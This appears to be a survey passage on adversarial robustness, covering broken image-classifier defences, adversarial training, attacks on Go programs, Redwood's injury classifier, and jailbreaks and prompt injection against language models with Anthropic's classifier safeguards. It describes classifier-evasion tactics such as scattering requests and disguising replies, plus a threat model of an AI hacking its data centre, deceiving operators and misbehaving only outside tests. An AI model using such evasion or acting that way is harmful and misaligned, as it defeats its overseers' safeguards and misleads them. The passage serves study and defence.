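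The team then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on them, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Other researchers began to treat the warning signs as a checklist and assumed that a defence showing none of them was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the signs do not cover every case, and that defences based on random noise often get most of their apparent robustness from spoiled gradients. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

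### Attacks designed for one defence

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen such defences from leading conferences and defeated them all, mostly with simpler attacks than the developers had used.

One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. A very small change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps and its gradient is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps, and claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the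 image. After 100 steps of their attack, accuracy was 0.16%, so adding the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each image and checking whether the network's scores changed unusually. Its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because they push the network to an abnormally high confidence or stop just past the boundary between two labels. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the detection rate to zero by picking an ordinary image from another class and altering the attack image until its scores matched the ordinary image's, both with and without noise.

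A third defence, a classifier that used several networks and random sampling, misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given try. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Croce and Hein instead offer a standard suite, *AutoAttack*, which has no settings for a developer to get wrong. It combines four attacks: two forms of Auto-PGD, one with each loss; an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label; and a score-based attack that needs no gradient and makes up to 5,000 queries. They tested it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was over 10%. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack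 a minimum test, not the ultimate attack. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), a program chooses which attacks to combine.

The public leaderboard RobustBench lists each defence's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest reliable figure from any attack. The two usually agree, but some differ by enough to change the ranking. MeanSparse, an extra processing step added to an adversarially trained network, raised the network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD with BPDA then lowered the MeanSparse figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's AutoAttack score.

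Another entry, a network with a component based on differential equations, had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding adversarial examples transferred from the network it was built on lowered this to 64.20%. A version of k-Winners-Take-All had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but running two of the suite's attacks with more restarts lowered this to 7.40%. A standard suite makes defences easier to compare, but a developer whose defence contains an unusual component still needs someone to attack that component specifically.

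### Rare failures in agents

Image attacks depend on a score that falls gradually as the input gets closer to failure. Testing an agent such as a simulated driver may not produce such a score, because each run either ends in a crash or doesn't. If crashes are rare, the results provide almost no information to guide the search.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, avoided this problem by using records from the agent's training. Agents fail more often early in training, and the team assumed that the finished agent would fail in similar situations. They trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they generated many starting situations, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. All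 the starting situations came from the ordinary distribution, so every failure they found could have happened in normal use.

They tested the method on two kinds of agent, with five agents of each kind. One kind drove a car around simulated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The table shows the median number of runs each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time.

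| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, guided search | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, random testing would take 77 hours on average to find one failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A random test of 300,000 runs, about as many as the humanoid had trained for, would still have had a more than 5% chance of finding no failures. A simpler search, which repeated the situations where the agent had failed in training, needed about 10,000 runs in the median case. But one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still failed in others.

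Like red teaming, this search changes how often each situation comes up, but Uesato and colleagues could correct for that because they knew how strongly the search favoured each one. If it tried one kind of situation four times as often as it would ordinarily arise, they counted each failure there as a quarter of a failure. A poor predictor makes the resulting estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average. If the predictor misses some dangerous situations, a short test will often underestimate the risk. The team suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the estimate from the random tests whenever those find several failures.

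They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version selected using the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one that would have been selected using random testing. All of these experiments were run in simulators, which label outcomes automatically and allow hundreds of thousands of runs. The guided method would also miss a kind of failure that first appears late in training, because the data from earlier agents would contain no examples of it.

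Kohli and colleagues describe another DeepMind method that needs no record of earlier failures. It uses gradient-free search to find situations that minimise the agent's expected reward. The method requires a reward that varies enough between runs to show which situations are harder.

### The dispute over causes

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this explanation, that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version. It found that the two lay in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. FGSM can evidently succeed even where its assumption is false, so its success is weak evidence for the linear explanation. The arithmetic about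 many small effects still holds for linear models.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to the data. They define a *feature* as any function that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each input. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, even faint ones people cannot see. An adversary can reverse these faint patterns without visibly changing the image.

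In one experiment, they trained a new network on images that looked mislabelled to a person. They changed each training image slightly so that an existing network misclassified it, then gave it the label that network had chosen. For example, they altered an image of a dog until the existing network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. The small changes must have carried information about the new labels that also applies to real images.

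Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, offered a partial alternative explanation, that the network might learn from faint traces of the new class's visible, robust features in the altered images. He calculated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 points of the network's 88% accuracy when trained on randomly relabelled data. They are a weaker explanation for a second version of the experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues gave every image of one class the same wrong label, for instance labelling every dog a cat. The visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer on the test, but the network still scored 43.7%.

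Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful features. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learns nothing that works on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. They take Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, in which two networks share adversarial examples because they have learned similar non-robust features. In their own tests, the types of network that learned best from the mislabelled data were also fooled most often by transferred examples.

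*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) doubts that fragile features are generally useful. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

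Recent papers have not settled on one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations, distinguishing examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is theoretical, and the claim in its title is about a common type of network rather than a dataset.

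The cause of a failure affects both testing and repair. A bug in one set of weights may not appear in any other network, so transfer attacks are likely to miss it and testers need to attack the system itself. Fragile features, however, will return whenever developers train a new network on the same data in the ordinary way. Changing the data can help. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on it produced a network with substantial robustness. But to build that set, they first had to produce a robust network by adversarial training.

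## Training a system on the failures found

Adversarial training means training a system on the failures that an attack finds. Most later work follows the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They look for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a training input, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes δ the adversary may make, such as all changes of up to ε per pixel. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change to each input that most increases the loss while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs. If S contains only δ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

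The formula takes the worst change to each input but still averages over inputs, so a low value gives no protection on an input that is far from anything in the training data.

### One round of training

For the image collection CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that takes many small gradient steps. One round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
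2. Move each image to a random point in its box, then take seven PGD steps of 2/255 each to raise the loss.
3. Put the altered images in place of the originals, but keep the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the altered images, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Go on to the next batch and attack again, because the weights have changed and the old attacks may no longer work.

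Step 4 needs justification because changing the weights also moves the worst point in the box. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the true worst point still gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth, and PGD finds the worst point only approximately, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the team's experiments.

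For example, the two-input network m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4 should give a positive output whenever both inputs lie between 0.1 and 1.9, but an attack finds (0.1, 0.1), where the output is −0.2. If training lowers the constant from 0.4 to 0.1, the output at that point rises to 0.1, which is the lowest output anywhere in the input range.

Suppose the training data also include the point (3, 0.1), where the output should be negative. The original network correctly gives −0.2 there, but the repaired one gives 0.1. To get both the box and this point right, training has to change another weight as well. Multiplying the second ReLU by 1.05 and setting the constant to 0.08 works, but by small margins, since the lowest output in the box is then 0.03 and the output at (3, 0.1) is −0.025.

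A robust network has to fit its boundary around whole boxes instead of single points, which takes a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks classified well after ordinary training but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

### Why a weak attack gives false robustness

A practical attack is not guaranteed to find the inner maximum, so the loss from the damaging change it does find is only a lower bound on the worst loss. Training lowers this bound, but the worst loss may not have fallen, because the network may instead have changed so that the attack no longer finds the worst point.

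The second happened when Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. With a large ε, the networks fitted the narrow set of examples this attack produces. They had no robustness against PGD and did poorly on ordinary images. A developer who tested such a network with the same one-step attack would see only its success against that attack. With a small ε, the loss is often close to linear across the box, so a single step lands near the point PGD would reach, and the one-step attack is reasonable to train against.

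Training against PGD gave more lasting results. The team's CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. To see whether PGD was missing points with much higher loss, the team ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme values. The team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

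Later attacks have mostly supported their claims. RobustBench lists their method at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published three years later. Two other defences on the same list, both published at leading conferences, score 0.28% and 0.26%.

### Image classifiers since then

As of April 2026, the leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for ε = 8/255 had 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images and 73.71% under attack. An ordinarily trained network had 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attack. The list contained nothing published after 2024, so it may be missing newer work.

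The leading network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why a problem with such small images remained unsolved after a decade, and whether more computing power would solve it. CIFAR-10 itself has too few images for large-scale adversarial training, so they used generative models to produce more. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

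L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount of both. With poorer images, B and E change.

The formula helps developers divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. By this formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. The team trained a network with 79 million weights using the same amount of computation and got 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point above the previous record. They then reached 73.71% with more computation.

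The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations. Such a long extrapolation is fragile, and it covers only one family of networks, trained by one method on one collection of images. A more efficient method could change it completely. Still, it is a strong reason to think that scaling up the 2024 method alone won't solve the problem.

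To find out why accuracy is predicted to stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the team tried to label the attacked versions. If people would label the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted limit.

Many of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. The team judged 727 of them invalid, using their own answers and those of the language model GPT-4. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the humans' to 96.46%.

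For those images the specification is wrong, because it requires the same label throughout a box in which the right label changes. Training on such examples can also teach a network the wrong answer, and the team found preliminary signs that attacks during training create invalid images too. But the human study was very small, and its subjects knew the purpose of the work. And because the attack targeted the network, 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them.

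### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly after standard training, but 87.3% after adversarial training. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, this may be because adversarial training teaches the network not to rely on non-robust features, which are useful for classifying unaltered images.

Developers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. TRADES, a widely used loss, is the sum of two terms. The first measures errors on the original image, and the second measures how far an attack can move the network's prediction from its prediction on that image. A larger multiplier on the second term favours robustness, and Bartoldson and colleagues set this multiplier to 5.

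On CIFAR-10, the loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk from about eight percentage points to about one. RobustBench lists a combination of an ordinary and a robust network that reaches 95.19% ordinary accuracy, higher than the ordinarily trained network on the list, and 69.71% robust accuracy. The main drawback now is the extra computation. A ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation, and the best results also need hundreds of millions of extra images.

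The protection may also end abruptly at the limit used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits despite changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply once the attack could make slightly larger changes.

### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

The board game Go looks like an easier case. Two players take turns placing stones, capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. An adversary can only make legal moves, and a player doesn't have to give up strength to become harder to exploit. The best programs also learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent from the start of training.

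*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions before each move. The attackers could run its network on any position but could not see the weights. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary started to win. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

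The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could affect the result, and trained a new adversary.

The second adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. It won 95.7% of games against the version with the new rule when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. Against the original KataGo, it still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it does not win by playing Go well. Human experts have learned to use the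 same strategy.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings, and the retrained program defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

One of their own defences repeated the cycle of attack and repair nine times. In each round, they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced the convolutional neural network, which KataGo and similar programs use, with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to evaluate.

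| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions (December 2023) | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
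| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, apparently predicting that it could capture one in return. A rule against repeating earlier positions made that capture illegal. KataGo's input includes a list of the moves this rule forbids.

The defences did make attacks harder. The original adversary had won 97% of games against undefended KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% against the defended program at the same setting. But Tseng and colleagues trained it with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat.

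After nine rounds, the defended program could beat all eight earlier adversaries, but variations on the same trick still worked. A person would find the new rings only slightly different from the old ones and no harder to handle. The program had evidently learned to deal with particular kinds of ring without grasping the general idea, which an amateur can pick up from a short explanation. Convolutional networks are an unlikely cause of this weakness, given the result for the vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

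### A classifier for injuries in stories

Go has exact rules, so a program can label every result, but in Redwood Research's experiment people had to judge each failure. Ziegler and colleagues built a system in which a language model proposed the next sentence of a story and a classifier estimated the chance that the sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a cut-off, the system discarded the sentence and tried again, up to 100 times.

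The team trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

- In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe. This and related examples added 1,492 snippets to the training data.
- In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets. The team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people label them, which added 12,514.
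- In the third, contractors rewrote snippets with a special tool, adding 4,904. The tool used gradients to highlight the words that mattered most to the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most.

The tool cut the time contractors needed to beat the original classifier by about a third. The three rounds of training roughly doubled their times, both with and without the tool. In the timed comparison with the tool, the interface still showed contractors a target of 5%, but the team had rescaled the scores so that this matched the stricter cut-off of about 0.2% used in the ordinary test.

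The later classifiers caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier ones. But attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that three rounds of attack had not removed.

On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. About 2.4% of the language model's unfiltered sentences introduced an injury. The estimated rate fell to 3.0 in 100,000 with the original classifier as a filter and 2.2 in 100,000 with the final one. The margins of error are 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6, so the difference between the classifiers could easily be chance. Most of the improvement over unfiltered sentences came from the very strict cut-off. It rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but this mattered little, because the language model could propose another sentence and raters liked the filtered stories about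 as much as the unfiltered ones.

Four months after the paper appeared, Ziegler, who posts as dmz, took a harsher view in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The team had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as they could tell, but fell well short. He regretted that their original announcement had given too positive an impression. After publication, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier let it through, estimating a 0.10% chance of injury.

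Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. It could then flag text in that style more readily without getting any better at detecting injuries elsewhere. He also blamed the team's instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious. Contractors therefore wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to a death the day before, and the training data contained few blatant ones. The team retrained the classifier only once during the third round, which let contractors reuse the same few tactics. Ziegler did not think the project showed that adversarial training fails, since better choices might have given a better result.

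### Failures the adversary cannot find

Adversarial training can correct only the failures found during training and others similar enough for the correction to carry over. If each further failure takes twice as long to find as the last, as in Christiano's arithmetic, some could remain when training ends. In Go, the correction carried over so poorly that an adversary could still win with a slightly different ring. In the nine-round experiment, searching for failures by training adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defended program to beat them.

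Some failures could occur only on inputs that no search would find. Suppose a system misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. An adversary with the weights might notice that the system checks for these factors, but could not work them out, and so could not produce a failing input for the training data. Someone who knew the factors could still cause the failure once the system was in use.

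One reply is to give the adversary more information. Redwood's tool did this by showing contractors which words affected the score, and Ziegler guessed that it helped far more with blatant injuries than with the borderline ones in the timed test. More computing power alone may not help if nobody can tell whether an attack has succeeded. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write the attacks. They pointed out that if such a model could recognise injuries the classifier missed, developers could use it to build a better classifier. Since the model had no such advantage, they rewarded it for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the snippet was harmless and one classifier had wrongly flagged it, and the model's snippets were also too similar to one another.

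Another reply is to make the adversary's task easier. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the network's internal activations directly, without having to find an input that produces them. In relaxed adversarial training, it only has to describe a situation in which the system would fail. Developers could use either method to train the system with the hidden factors without knowing what the factors are. Tseng and colleagues suggest both methods as ways to find attacks more efficiently. However, some of the failures found this way may not correspond to any possible input, and training against them could worsen ordinary performance for no benefit.

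Ziegler would also choose different failures to study. Redwood's classifier could miss an injury because it misunderstood a sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned with what people want. He worries most about catastrophes that take skill to cause, such as an AI system breaking into its own data centre and feeding its operators false information. He argues that a system capable of this should be able to refrain easily, given the right incentives. If so, training would only have to teach it to avoid certain things it already knows how to do, rather than to recognise every possible injury. But a system with that much skill might also recognise an artificial test and misbehave only outside it, in which case adversarial training would have no failures to train on.

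## Defending language models against deliberate attack

Attackers search for inputs that make language models fail, as they do with image classifiers and Go programs, but the search is different for text. An attacker can shift every pixel of an image slightly, but has to replace a token outright. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and an attack can be thousands of tokens long. Small changes in wording also have unpredictable effects, so gradients are an unreliable guide. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that GCG, a well-known gradient attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token suffix. Human experts routinely do better by trial and error.

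Harmful advice also has no exact definition, so people or other models have to judge the replies. Attackers can exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the model's.

A language model also receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any documents it reads as one stream of text. It relies on its training alone to tell the instructions it should follow from the material it should only read. This makes two kinds of attack possible. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer wants it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for the user. The model may then harm the user by leaking their data, deleting their files or sending messages in their name.

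Developers worry most about *universal* jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines these as prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and produce detailed, specific answers. A novice trying to make a chemical weapon needs correct help at every step and cannot check the answers. If each of ten steps independently has a 60% chance of a full answer, the novice gets all ten only 0.6% of the time, whereas a universal jailbreak would supply nearly all the answers.

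### How the defences work

*Refusal training* teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers fine-tune it on such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. This works on plain requests but often fails on disguised ones. Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons that had worked on a model without refusal training. The company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with refusal training as its only safeguard, blocked 14% of them.

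Adversarial training on text uses written attacks as training examples. Two defences against prompt injection, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train a model this way to carry out the user's task and ignore any instructions in the accompanying data. Circuit Breakers instead trains on activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. It alters the model so that activations that would normally lead to a harmful reply no longer produce a coherent one.

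A *safeguard classifier* is a separate model that scores the user's input, the reply or both, and blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold. The attacker then has to get past both models at once. As with Redwood's injury classifier, a stricter threshold also blocks more harmless text.

Developers can also defend a model by using more computation when it answers. A model that reasons in writing before it replies has more chance to recognise a disguised request, and a monitor can read the reasoning too. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the model's software tools returned in the first run. If the model still tries to send the same email or delete the same file, the instruction probably came from the tool output.

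### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* take their name from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the system should permit and what it should block. For chemistry, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. Sharma and colleagues build the classifiers as follows:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless replies.
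2. Other programs multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The team fine-tune one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs, adding ordinary harmless text to both sets of training data.
4. In use, the output classifier updates its score after every token and stops the reply as soon as the score passes the threshold.

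The output classifier has to classify a reply before it is finished, so the team train it to predict from each partial reply whether the whole reply will be harmful. Late in training, they use the highest score so far as the prediction, because a system cannot reverse its decision to stop a reply.

To test the system, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The team estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When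 the team required all of that detail instead of half, no report contained answers to more than five.

Many of the best reports exploited the automated grader. Some participants reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others elicited replies that scored well because they were very long. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team discovered that a software error had let participants see up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

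However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. The team then trained classifiers for chemical weapons that needed less compute and had a longer list of permitted content. These raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. They blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. However, the human testers had spent their thousands of hours attacking the earlier version, which refused 44% of traffic. A version of the improved classifiers covering all CBRN weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

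### The 2026 successor

More red teaming broke the 2025 design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions in a new test with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. These took an average of 27 hours to find. Some attacks got a request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking text. Others had the model disguise its reply to get it past the output classifier, which could not see the question. Such disguises can make the model less capable; for example, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

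Anthropic's first remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It used 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the team then used a lightweight classifier to screen all traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's own activations. It takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced those activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. The combination works better than either alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

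In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is any attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Cost relative to older system | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
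| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model, assuming the older classifiers added about a quarter, as they did in 2025. In a month-long trial on real traffic, where its decisions did not affect users, it flagged one exchange in 2,000 (0.05%). Some of those flags may have been correct, so the rate of wrong refusals could be lower. The improvement over the older design is much smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with the 2025 figure of 0.38% suggests, because their own version of that design refused only 0.073%.

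The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker than the evidence that it costs less. Attackers made 198,000 queries to it over an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But at the older system's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, that many queries would produce only 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turned up independently, attackers would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the final system were no more robust. Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

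### Published defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Two of the team, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier helped to break defences for image classifiers.

Their automated attacks repeat a cycle of proposing inputs, running them, scoring the results and using the scores to write better inputs. In one version, a language model writes the inputs and reinforcement learning updates its weights to favour what worked. In another, a language model varies the most successful inputs so far. The team also used gradients and held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

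| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the method |

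These figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. The team also assumed that the attacker had plentiful computing power, and let the attack on the classifiers use their confidence scores, which a commercial service would probably hide. Most of the classifiers tested were small models, and none were Anthropic's.

Much of what researchers learned from image classifiers also applies to language models. Training a model on old attacks, or showing that it withstands them in a test, gives little assurance that it will withstand new ones. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when developers generate new attacks throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues did, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. A single input can also fool both a detector and the model it protects, so adding a detector does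 not solve the problem.

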